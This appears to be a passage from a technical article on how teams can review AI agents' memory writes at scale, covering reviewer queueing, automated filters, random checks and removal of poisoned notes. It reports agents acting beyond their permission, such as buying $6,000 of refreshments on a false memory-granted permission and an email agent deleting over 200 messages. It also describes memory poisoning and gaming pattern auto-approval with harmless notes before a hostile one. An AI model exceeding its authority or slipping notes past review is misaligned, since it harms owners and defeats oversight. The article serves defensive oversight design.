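These figures assume that reviewers are on duty every day of the week. If they work five days in seven, 1.4 times as many are needed, and if they are busy only 70 per cent of the time, that number must be divided by 0.7. The large fleet would then need 2,000 × 1.4 / 0.7 = 4,000 reviewers, before any allowance for holidays. The small fleet, which one engineer can run alone, would need seven.

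If agents with narrow, repetitive work write only one note every ten hours, all these numbers fall to a tenth. The small fleet would then need two hours of review a day, which one person could do. At a minute per note, the large fleet would still need 200 reviewers on duty.

### Why waits grow before review time runs out

Notes arrive at uneven intervals. When three come at once, two have to wait, and a reviewer who is busy nearly all the time has few free minutes to catch up.

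Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, apply the simplest queueing model to a remote pilot who makes radio calls to air traffic control on behalf of several air taxis. In this model, calls arrive at random at an average rate λ, one person completes them at an average rate μ, and the queue can grow without limit. The length of a call also varies at random. The mean time from a call's arrival to its completion is

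W = 1 / (μ − λ)

For a memory queue, μ is 1 divided by the decision time, and λ is utilisation multiplied by μ. Substituting these gives

mean time to a decision = decision time / (1 − utilisation)

The table applies this to the six-hour reviewer who breaks even at 72 agents, with one-minute decisions and one note per task.

| Utilisation | Agents | Mean time to a decision | Mean number of notes pending |
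|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 70% | 50 | 3.3 minutes | 2.3 |
| 80% | 58 | 5 minutes | 4 |
| 90% | 65 | 10 minutes | 9 |
| 95% | 68 | 20 minutes | 19 |
| 99% | 71 | 100 minutes | 99 |

Going from 58 agents to 68 adds less than a fifth to the work but quadruples the time each note takes. At 100 per cent of review capacity, the formula gives no finite time because the queue keeps growing.

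Saephan and Sadler found the same curve with simulated pilots. As the number of aircraft rose from four to twelve, utilisation rose from 28 to 80 per cent. Each call took about 14 seconds throughout, but the mean time to complete one, including the wait, rose from 20 to 70 seconds. Saephan and Sadler cite earlier studies in which operators performed worse above 70 per cent utilisation, and 70 per cent of twelve agents is about eight, the number suggested above. They doubt that one limit suits every kind of work. They also point out that their model is a best case because it leaves out the time a pilot needs to switch between calls.

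Decision times vary more than the simple model assumes, because most notes take seconds and a few take minutes. For the queue with a mean decision time of 39 seconds, the simple model predicts that at 80 per cent utilisation a note waits an average of 2.6 minutes before the reviewer opens it. Using the actual mix of decision times raises that average to 7.8 minutes, because many quick notes wait behind a slow one.

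Sharing one queue shortens the wait for a decision, because a slow note holds up only one reviewer. With four reviewers at 80 per cent utilisation, the mean time to a decision is about 1.7 minutes, compared with five minutes if each has a separate queue. At 95 per cent, it is about 5.5 minutes instead of 20. The number of decisions per reviewer stays the same.

A 20-minute wait is serious for an aircraft but usually harmless for a note, which already waits for hours if the reviewer opens the queue once a day. In memory review, high utilisation is a problem less because of the delay than because it leaves the reviewer no spare time to catch up after a burst of writes and pressures them to skim.

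### Bursts, nights and notes that go stale

The queueing model assumes that notes arrive independently, but in practice many will arrive together, when sessions end and background extraction runs, or after a consolidation pass. Suppose a reviewer can judge 60 notes a day, and five working days bring 20, 20, 20, 20 and 160. Average utilisation is 80 per cent, but 100 notes are left over at the end of the fifth day. If new notes keep arriving at 20 a day, the reviewer gets to the last of the 160 two working days later and clears the queue a day after that. If the fifth day is a Friday and nobody works at the weekend, some of its notes wait until Tuesday.

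Long queues can form even when utilisation is low. With the number of aircraft fixed, some of Saephan and Sadler's least busy runs had longer peak queues than typical runs because calls came in clusters separated by quiet periods.

Night coverage matters even more when agents run around the clock. Four people could review the small fleet's 1,200 daily notes. If they all work the same six hours, 900 notes accumulate while they are away. Together they review 240 notes an hour while 50 new ones arrive, so clearing the backlog takes 4.7 hours of their shift, and a note waits about eight and a half hours on average. If the same four people work one after another, including at night, one reviewer is always on duty at 83 per cent utilisation, and the queueing formula gives a mean time of six minutes from arrival to decision.

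Long waits also give reviewers more to check. In the MemTrace logs, 57 per cent of records concerned a file that the agent later changed. Xu and colleagues estimate that after 1,000 logged events, about half the records had at least one file that had changed. A note about a developer's preferences may not depend on any file, but a reviewer who opens a day-old note about code has to check it against the current version of the code as well as the one the agent saw.

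That extra check can be enough to overload a queue. If decisions take 1.5 minutes instead of one because the notes are old, a reviewer at 80 per cent utilisation goes to 120 per cent. The backlog then grows, the notes get older, and more of them need the extra check. Agents may also add to the backlog, because an agent working without the pending Redis note may see the same tests fail again and propose the note a second time. A queue that was stable for months could therefore stay overloaded after one bad week, until someone adds review time or discards old notes.

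### When one person can approve everything

Many users can manage per-write approval. A developer with one agent that saves one or two notes per task has five to ten notes a day to judge, which takes five to ten minutes. At the 0.15 notes per task in Renor's experiment, an hour of review a day would cover 80 agents. Zhang and colleagues also detected no extra workload for MemoSync's users from handling their approvals.

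This suggests a different remedy from hiring reviewers, which is to keep writes rare enough for one person to approve. Rearranging the break-even formula and limiting utilisation to 70 per cent gives the number of notes each agent may propose:

maximum write rate = 0.7 × review minutes per day / (number of agents × decision time)

With an hour of review a day and one-minute decisions, twelve agents could propose 3.5 notes each per day, and 50 agents could propose 0.84 each. The limit for 50 agents is strict but workable if they save only what a developer corrects. With 30,000 agents and one reviewer working six hours a day, each agent could propose one note every 119 days. Ten reviewers would raise that to one every twelve days. At that scale, most agents would have to be prevented from writing notes.

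Even a few notes can be very useful. In Saha's test of long sessions, an agent read ten facts once, at the start of a session that its software summarised repeatedly. The facts disappeared at the first summary and were missing from 106 of the 108 summaries. In a comparison run, the software kept the same ten facts in a memory store and put them back into the agent's context after each of 138 summaries. All ten arrived intact every time, and a person could have approved those notes in ten minutes.

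In that experiment, however, Saha knew in advance which facts the agent would need. A strict limit may exclude notes whose value becomes clear only later. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this happened to their automatic-memory group, and that the store's 50-entry limit and the system's summaries removed debugging methods and code patterns the agent could have reused. People who shared an unlimited file with the agent scored higher on the programming tasks but lost track of what the file contained.

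MemTrace gives the best evidence that a large number of records can be useful. With the same model and agent software, it raised the share of DeepSWE tasks solved from 35.4 to 56.6 per cent. A version that stored the records without linking them to each other or to code solved only 32.1 per cent, so volume alone did not explain the gain. MemTrace's developers ran these tests themselves. The records helped within single tasks, so it isn't known whether notes kept between sessions would help as much. A team that keeps writes rare may be giving up something valuable, but the loss hasn't been measured for most of the agents in the table of break-even sizes.

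### What overload looked like in code review

Software companies have already seen AI tools produce more work than people can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. By April 2026, pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

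| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, so the number with such a comment rose by a factor of about 3.1 × 21 / 39 = 1.7. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average reviewer commented on only about a tenth more pull requests. This is consistent with the logs, in which the median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, as the break-even formula assumes, and to have met the extra demand by approving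 without comment or leaving the work to software.

Code quality did not visibly suffer, perhaps because much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The measures miss outages and code that becomes harder to maintain, so he and his colleagues claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality. A similar result would be less reassuring for memory, because people may not trace a fault to a stored note and so never remove the note.

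The evidence comes from one company with generous AI budgets, and the review figures are trends without a comparison group. Part of the shift was deliberate, since the company eventually sent many pull requests through automated review and approval. Even so, people reviewing memory writes under the same pressure could easily follow this pattern, approving writes on schedule while checking fewer of them.

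### Signs of overload in a memory queue

Most signs of overload have harmless explanations too, so it's best to look at several together.

| Sign | What to count | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The backlog grows | Notes pending at the end of each day, over at least two weeks | A holiday or one large consolidation pass |
| Notes wait longer | Age of the oldest pending note, and the wait that nine notes in ten stay under | The reviewer has set a few hard notes aside |
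| Decisions get faster when the queue is long | Median decision time on busy and quiet days | Busy days bring more duplicates |
| Silent approvals increase | Approvals where the reviewer neither edited the note nor opened its evidence | The notes have become better |
| Reviewers miss more planted errors | Catch rate on test notes | Too few test notes to tell |
| Notes go stale in the queue | Pending notes whose files have changed since the proposal | The edits don't affect what the notes claim |
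| Agents repeat pending notes | New proposals that match one already waiting | Several agents read the same file |
| People avoid the queue | Bulk approvals, new auto-accept rules and writes with no recorded decision | The team chose to exempt some writes |

The most serious sign is reviewers deciding faster while catching a smaller share of errors, because bad notes are then reaching the store. A growing backlog is less dangerous in the short term, since agents can't yet read the notes in it. Teams may be tempted to deal with the backlog first because it is easier to see than missed errors, which only show up in tests.

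The number of notes approved per day is a poor guide to whether reviewers are reading them. One company measured its progress by merged pull requests, and that count rose while written comments became rarer. If a backlog suddenly disappears while agents are proposing as many notes as before and nobody has added review time, someone may have approved a few hundred notes without reading them.

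## What to put in place of approving every write

A team that can no longer approve every write can have its agents propose fewer notes, let software decide some cases, approve patterns instead of single notes, check a random sample, or make bad notes easy to remove. A large fleet will probably need all of these. The agent counts in the table assume one reviewer who spends an hour a day at one minute per decision, and five notes per agent per day.

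| Substitute | When it becomes useful | Effect on review work |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer writes | From about 8 agents | Falls in proportion to the writes avoided |
| Filtering by software | From about 8 to 22 agents | Falls by about 30 to 60 per cent |
| Rules that approve a pattern | Dozens of agents with repetitive work | Falls by the share of writes that match a rule |
| Random checks | Hundreds of agents | Stays at a few hundred checks, whatever the fleet size |
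| Recovery | At any scale, and essential once notes enter the store unread | No daily review, but hours of work after an incident |

### Fewer writes

The simplest limit is a cap on memory size. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* says its Hermes agent has two memory files, limited to 2,200 characters for the agent's own notes and 1,375 for the user's preferences. Together they hold about 600 words, or two dozen short notes, which a person can read in two and a half minutes. An owner could read the whole memory once a day instead of approving each write. This would take about two hours a day for 50 agents with separate memories, and about 1,250 hours a day for 30,000.

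A cap on memory size doesn't limit the number of writes, however. When the memory fills up, the agent consolidates its entries, according to Nous Research, so one addition becomes two or more writes. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* lists a write_approval setting that apparently lets owners require approval for these writes, although Barbaste and colleagues don't mention such a step in their July account of Hermes's memory.

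Repeated rewriting can also distort notes. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) followed notes through several rounds of consolidation. When the model Gemma did the writing, the share of notes with altered timing rose from 8 per cent at the start to 70 per cent by the fourth round. The share with changes such as a plan becoming an accomplished fact rose from 16 to 78 per cent. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. The owner of a capped memory might notice the problem when an approved note becomes shorter and more confident, or when the agent asks for something it used to know.

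Merging duplicates before review has a more predictable effect. If software merges a third of the proposals into others, the same reviewer can cover 1.5 times as many agents, as long as the software doesn't combine notes that contradict each other.

Expiry dates limit how long an unnoticed error lasts but leave the number of proposals unchanged. For example, a note about a migration in progress might expire after two weeks. A false note can still do harm until it expires, and some useful notes will expire too. If agents keep proposing notes that have just expired, the period is probably too short. Expiry rules also need testing. Munirathinam ran the same checks on five memory stores connected to memorywire and found that three treated an empty expiry rule as matching every memory.

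A team can also stop asking agents for notes and let them read old session logs instead. Coding agents already keep these logs, and a small program can present a project's past sessions as read-only files. An agent investigating why a function looks odd can search these files with the same tools it uses on code. Log entries that a later session reads still count as memory writes, but reviewers have less to approve because a log records what happened without adding a summary to verify. Logs also preserve failed attempts, which summaries often leave out.

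A later agent may take an earlier agent's guess, or hostile text from a web page, as fact. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) found a related problem in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* when they fed agents' logs of their own decisions back into memory. The models maintaining the memory created 171 permission records that cited only the agents' log lines, compared with four when the added text was neutral. A warning sign is an agent that justifies an action by citing an earlier agent when it should have cited a person or a test.

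### Letting software sort the candidates

A filter stores some candidate writes automatically, rejects others and sends the rest to a person. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) compared several filters, including their own, GovMem, which treats repetition as weak evidence.

GovMem first groups similar observations into one candidate note and records where each observation came from. It then estimates how much independent support the note has, so that observations from the same prompt, tool or earlier event aren't counted separately. Next, it looks for evidence against the note and checks whether the note applies to the project and version where an agent would use it. Based on these steps, it stores the note, rejects it or sends it for review.

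The main test used 120 candidates from reports and 79 recorded sessions, all from the researchers' own project. Human labelers marked 67 of the 120 as safe to store. In the table, capacity gain is the factor increase in the number of agents one reviewer can cover, calculated as 1 divided by the review burden.

| Filter | Sent to a person | Stored automatically | Bad among those stored | Good notes stored without review | Capacity gain |
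|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check of source and scope only | 4% | 105 | 37% | 99% | 24 |
| GovMem | 69% | 31 | 3% | 45% | 1.4 |
| Review of every note without independent support | 49% | about 61 | 3% | 88% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 38% | 72 | 10% | 97% | 2.7 |

A reviewer who could cover 12 agents unaided could cover 17 with GovMem, 24 with the simpler rule and 32 with GPT-5.5. The actual gains are probably smaller, because the filters leave the harder notes to the reviewer. If those notes took 90 seconds each instead of 60, GovMem would save no time.

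The simpler rule, which sends a person every note that lacks independent support, matched GovMem's error rate with much less review. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest GovMem mainly for teams that want a detailed record of the evidence for each decision.

For the fleet of 50 agents with 1,200 candidates a day, the simpler rule would leave about 590 notes for people to judge and store about 20 bad ones. GPT-5.5 would leave only 450 but store about 70 bad ones. For the fleet of 30,000, GPT-5.5 would still leave people 270,000 notes a day.

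In a large fleet, it may be better to discard the notes that such a judge sends to review. GPT-5.5 sent 45 notes to review, and the reported rates imply that only two of them were good. A team that discarded all 45 would have lost 3 per cent of the good notes and needed no reviewer. Some of the other 43 might have become useful after a person corrected them, so the full loss would be somewhat larger. Discarding the notes that GovMem sent to review would have lost more than half of the good notes.

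These error rates are based on few cases. GovMem's 3 per cent is one bad note out of 31. On the 35 candidates the researchers had set aside for a final check, its rate was 11 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from zero to 37.5 per cent.

GovMem did much worse on notes from outside the project. Qi and colleagues collected 361 candidate notes from public logs of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, and selected 133 for closer review. Eleven had passed an automated verification check, 72 had been chosen for storage by GovMem's rule even though they already looked suspicious, and 50 were borderline. Two people judged every note separately. After their disagreements were resolved, 114 notes were rejected, 19 were left for further review, and none were found safe to store automatically.

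The rejected notes included all eleven that had passed the automated check. The check had wrongly counted standard test output, warnings, file listings and the agent's own commentary as proof. Since the researchers picked notes that were likely to cause trouble, the result is weak evidence about the average outside note. But a rule that wrongly stored one note in its home project wrongly chose at least 72 from the outside pool. A team should therefore test a filter on its own agents' notes before relying on it.

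A failing filter can appear to work because the queue gets shorter and nobody sees the notes that went straight into the store. The team can detect the failure only by checking some of those notes.

### What automated reviewers let through

Many automated reviewers ask a model whether the conversation supports a proposed note. Liu and Zhao tested this on 391 notes, 78 of them unsupported, from two public collections of long conversations. Three open-weight models, each using three checking methods, accepted between 59 and 90 per cent of the unsupported notes. If every note had been stored, 20 per cent of the stored notes would have been unsupported. Liu and Zhao's figures imply that the best combination of model and method would reduce this to about 14 per cent.

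Notes often combine true statements into a false one. In one conversation, a woman hoped to found a sports academy, and a separate passage mentioned that her friends were supportive. The stored note described her as building the academy with their support.

Incomplete citations cause the opposite error, because a person or model that reads only the cited passages may reject many good notes. The cited passages were not enough to support the note in 43 per cent of cases in one collection and 51 per cent in the other. Earlier parts of the conversation supplied the missing evidence in about 60 per cent of those cases.

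Asking for more thorough checks didn't solve the problem. When Liu and Zhao had a model verify four additional details, all of them true, the share of valid notes Gemma accepted fell from 93 to 3 per cent. Rejecting a valid note also does harm. On questions that depended on a memory, removing it raised the failure rate by more than 90 percentage points, about as much as replacing it with a distorted version.

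GPT-5.5 did much better in the GovMem test, where it automatically stored only seven of the 53 unsafe notes. It is probably a stronger reviewer than the open-weight models, but it also had information about where the evidence came from, and all the notes came from one project. The labels also differ, because models produced most of Liu and Zhao's labels and people checked a sample. A team can't assume that either error rate will apply to its own notes.

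Notes about permissions are a harder case. Cerruti and colleagues tested seven models that maintained a memory of who was allowed to do what, and two that acted on it. In one example, an approver let a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then later narrowed the permission to lunches only. An entry in a purchasing system then listed the supplier under lunches and reception refreshments. The model updating the memory treated this entry as permission, and the acting model ordered $6,000 of refreshments.

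When a model updated structured memory records step by step, the records falsely permitted up to 45 per cent of the unauthorised requests. When a false permission was present, the acting model carried out the forbidden action in 99 per cent of trials. After the researchers replaced the faulty memory with a correct one, the model did so in one of 390 trials, so better behaviour from the acting model would have helped little.

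Models were also poor at choosing the correct memory. When the writing models produced eight versions each, at least one was exactly right in 54 per cent of cases, but a separate reviewing model picked a correct one in only 25 per cent. The table shows what other safeguards achieved.

| Safeguard | Unauthorised actions, before and after | Legitimate actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only permissions whose cited sources were all entitled to grant them | 23.5% to 7.3% | 93.1% to 53.2% |
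| Have the model extract changes and let fixed code apply them | 23.4% to 9.3% | 93.0% to 68.6% |
| Tell the model to record only permissions from authorised people | 27.7% to 13.5% | 94.5% to 92.2% |
| Rebuild the memory from the full history after every three updates | 27.7% to 4.3% | 94.5% to 96.0% |

Rebuilding looks best and adds no review work, but the writing model has to read up to three times as much text, and the benefit depends on timing. In one procurement test, unauthorised actions were at 2.5 per cent when the rebuild came after the misleading messages, and at 48.1 per cent when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. In the cybersecurity tasks, the instruction to the model raised unauthorised actions from 10.5 to 20.4 per cent because more of the model's updates failed. The histories were invented, so these rates may not carry over to real organisations, but they suggest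 that a team should leave the final decision on permissions to a person.

### Approving a pattern once

A reviewer who has approved twenty similar notes may want to stop seeing them. memorywire can accept candidates automatically after a run of consistent decisions, but Munirathinam reports no test of this option, so its effect on the error rate is unknown. If 60 per cent of notes match an approved pattern, the option leaves the reviewer 40 per cent to check, and the reviewer can cover 2.5 times as many agents.

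The weak point is the first set of decisions. With b and c again as the share of bad notes and the share of those caught, the chance of N approvals in a row is

(1 − b × c)^N

if the reviewer never rejects a good note. With 10 per cent bad notes, the results depend heavily on how carefully the reviewer reads.

| Approvals required | Reviewer catches 90% of bad notes | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
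| 10 | 39% | 87% |
| 20 | 15% | 76% |
| 50 | 1% | 50% |

The lower catch rate comes from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. A careless reviewer with that catch rate has an even chance of approving 50 notes in a row, after which the software would treat the pattern as safe. If 40 such notes arrive each day, four bad ones then enter the store. Nobody reviews the pattern after that, so no rejection can correct the rule.

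The error can also spread to later notes. Suppose the rule accepts a false note that the API tests need Redis. Agents write scripts that start Redis, then cite those scripts as evidence in later notes. The new notes match the approved pattern and agree with what is already in the store, so even a human reviewer might find them convincing. An attacker could exploit the same rule by sending enough harmless notes before a hostile one.

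A narrow rule limits the damage from bad notes. It might cover only corrected file paths from one agent on one project, where software can confirm that the file exists. It's also sensible to let each rule lapse after a month and to keep sending a random 5 per cent of matching notes to a person. If the person rejects one, the software should suspend the rule and return everything the rule accepted to the queue. memorywire's log makes this possible because it records each automatic decision. Without such checks, people may not notice a bad note until it makes an agent fail at a task.

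### Random checks

Random checks estimate what share of the notes entering the store are bad. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen notes and finds no bad ones, the true rate is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, by the 3/n rule. The total number of notes makes almost no difference to this result, so at five minutes per note the review takes 25 hours whether the agents produce 1,200 notes a day or 720,000.

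The number of bad notes that could remain depends on how many notes the fleet writes. One per cent is 12 notes a day for a fleet that writes 1,200, and 7,200 for a fleet that writes 720,000. To bring the limit for the larger fleet down to 72 a day, reviewers would have to check 30,000 notes and find nothing wrong, which would take 2,500 hours.

The bound also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad note. If they catch only a share c, the upper limit is about

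3 / (n × c)

With 300 checks, the limit is 1.25 per cent at a catch rate of 80 per cent and 7.4 per cent at a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. In the large fleet, 7.4 per cent is about 53,000 notes a day. Reviewers should therefore give each sampled note a full trace check, and a team with little time should check fewer notes before it starts checking them quickly.

Rare kinds of note need a sample of their own. If one note in a thousand changes a permission, a random sample of 300 has a 74 per cent chance of containing none. Bad notes may also arrive in clusters, for instance when one hostile web page reaches many agents on the same afternoon. A sample spread over a month can easily miss that afternoon, so it helps to check extra notes after an unusual burst of writes.

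Sampling does not protect agents that have already read a bad note. When a reviewer finds one, a useful next step is to look for others from the same session, source or rule. This is possible only if the store recorded where each note came from.

### Removing bad notes afterwards

Once notes enter the store without individual approval, the team has to assume some are bad and be able to remove them. The most useful information for this is each note's provenance, a record of the agent, session and source it came from.

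PurgeBench is the benchmark behind Munirathinam's test of seven ways to clean a poisoned memory store. Its score is

recovery score = harmonic mean of (hostile entries removed, useful entries kept) × resistance to the hostile content returning

A perfect recovery scores 1. Doing nothing and deleting the whole store both score 0. A procedure that removed 80 per cent of the hostile entries, kept 90 per cent of the useful ones and let no removed entry return would score 0.85.

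Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of the seven procedures. Software that searched the text for signs of an attack scored 0.036, because it looked for known attack patterns and leaked secrets, while the hostile entries were plausible false facts. Every automatic method failed on hostile instructions inside legitimate notes. For these, memorywire's recovery tool sets the suspicious notes aside and lets a person decide. The tool can also preview its changes, and its deletions are reversible by default.

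The test covered only attacks, but deletion by source should also help with honest mistakes. For example, a team might learn that a configuration file is out of date and want to find every note based on it. The search will miss notes that don't cite the file, and the incomplete citations in Liu and Zhao's data suggest there could be many.

Keeping the memory files under git makes bad notes easier to remove, because a developer can undo the change that added one and keep the good notes that came later. After consolidation, undoing that change may not be enough, because the bad claim may have spread into several rewritten notes. It is then safer to rebuild the memory from the original session logs without the bad source, which is possible only if the team has kept the logs.

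Separate stores reduce the number of agents that a bad note can reach. If 50 agents share a store and each runs five sessions a day, a bad note that goes undiscovered for four days could reach up to 1,000 sessions, compared with 20 if the store belongs to one agent. A reasonable compromise is to let each project keep its own notes and require approval before a note moves to a store that other projects read.

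Deleting a note does not undo what agents did because of it. The team also has to find the affected sessions and check their code changes, messages and purchases. memorywire logs every memory search, and Codex tracks citations when it loads memories into a new session, according to Barbaste and colleagues. The team could start its search from either record.

A team that uses coding agents can have software link each session's record to the commit the session produced, and let other people's agents read the record only after the team has merged the commit. The team's normal code review and tests then control what becomes shared memory, so there is no separate queue for reviewing memory. Each record is also tied to an exact version of the code, which makes it easy to see when a later change may have made the record obsolete.

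The arrangement works less well for information that belongs to no commit, such as a deadline or a user's preference. Lessons from abandoned branches would never reach shared memory, though these branches often show what does not work. A merge shows only that the team accepted the code, and the agent's explanation of it could still be wrong. Where reviewers approve most changes without comment, as He and colleagues found they often did at one company, the shared memory will have had little real review.

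### Writes that still need a person

Some notes are worth having a person review, however many notes agents write, because one error can cause serious harm. The clearest case is a note that grants or widens a permission, such as the right to spend money, deploy software or read private data. Notes that tell agents to skip a test, ignore a warning or act without asking are also worth reviewing. The same applies to any instruction from an outside web page or message, and to any note that will enter a store that many projects read.

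A person should also approve any write that deletes or rewrites a safeguard. Cerruti and colleagues cite a February 2026 case in which software shortened an email agent's context and lost the owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent deleted more than 200 messages that it was only supposed to review.

When a write withdraws a permission, it is safer for the software to apply it at once and have a person check it afterwards, even though a mistaken withdrawal will block legitimate work for a while. In the cybersecurity tasks, most false permissions came from failed updates, which left old permissions active. A withdrawal that waits in a review queue also leaves the old permission active.

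Software that tries to recognise these notes by their wording will miss some. It is more reliable to keep permissions and safety instructions in a separate file or access-control system that agents can read but not change. An agent then looks up the current permission each time it needs one, so a stray sentence in its notes has no authority.

### Plans for three scales

A developer with one coding agent can keep approving every write, since this takes only minutes a day. It's worth putting the memory folder under git, writing the agent's permissions by hand in an instruction file, and reading the list of changes after each consolidation pass. If the agent records every finished step, the developer can leave those records as searchable logs and approve only the few notes the agent loads automatically. This should work for up to about eight agents.

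For the project with 50 agents, the plan below reduces review work from 20 hours a day to about three. It assumes that one agent in four may write lasting notes, that a third of the proposals are duplicates, and that 5 per cent are kinds that a person must review.

| Step | Notes per day | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 agents write one note an hour | 1,200 | 20 hours, if a person approves each |
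| Only 12 agents may write | 288 | |
| Software merges a third of the proposals | 192 | |
| A person checks the sensitive 5 per cent for five minutes each | 10 | 50 minutes |
| A person spends a minute on each other note without independent support | 89 | 89 minutes |
| A person checks a tenth of the automatically stored notes for five minutes each | 9 | 45 minutes |

With allowances for weekends and uneven arrivals, this needs about one full-time reviewer, compared with seven for approving everything. If the simpler rule from the GovMem study performs as well here as it did there, about three bad notes a day will still enter the store. After about a month, the random checks will total 300, enough to show whether the real number is much higher. Until then, notes should expire after a few weeks and stay within the project.

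The platform with 30,000 agents has to start from the opposite default, in which agents keep no lasting memory unless their work requires it. The next table assumes that one agent in twenty needs lasting memory and that half of the proposed writes are duplicates.

| Step | Notes per day | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|
| All 30,000 agents write one note an hour | 720,000 | 12,000 hours, if a person approves each |
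| Only 1,500 agents may write | 36,000 | |
| Software merges half of the proposals | 18,000 | |
| A person checks the sensitive 5 per cent for five minutes each | 900 | 75 hours |
| An automated judge stores 60 per cent of the rest and discards the others | 10,260 stored | None |
| A person checks a random sample of the stored notes for five minutes each | 300 | 25 hours |
| A person checks notes proposed for platform-wide memory for five minutes each | 60 | 5 hours |

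The total of 105 hours a day requires about 35 reviewers with the same allowances, compared with 4,000 for approving every write. Moving permissions out of memory would reduce the largest item further.

This plan allows many errors. If the judge performs as GPT-5.5 did in the GovMem study, about 1,000 of the notes it stores each day will be bad, and the daily sample should contain about 29 of them. The platform therefore has to keep each note the judge stores inside its own project, give it a short expiry date and record its source. The team should also rehearse removing bad notes before an incident. It can plant a harmless, marked note, let agents copy and consolidate it for a week, and then time how long it takes to find and delete every version.
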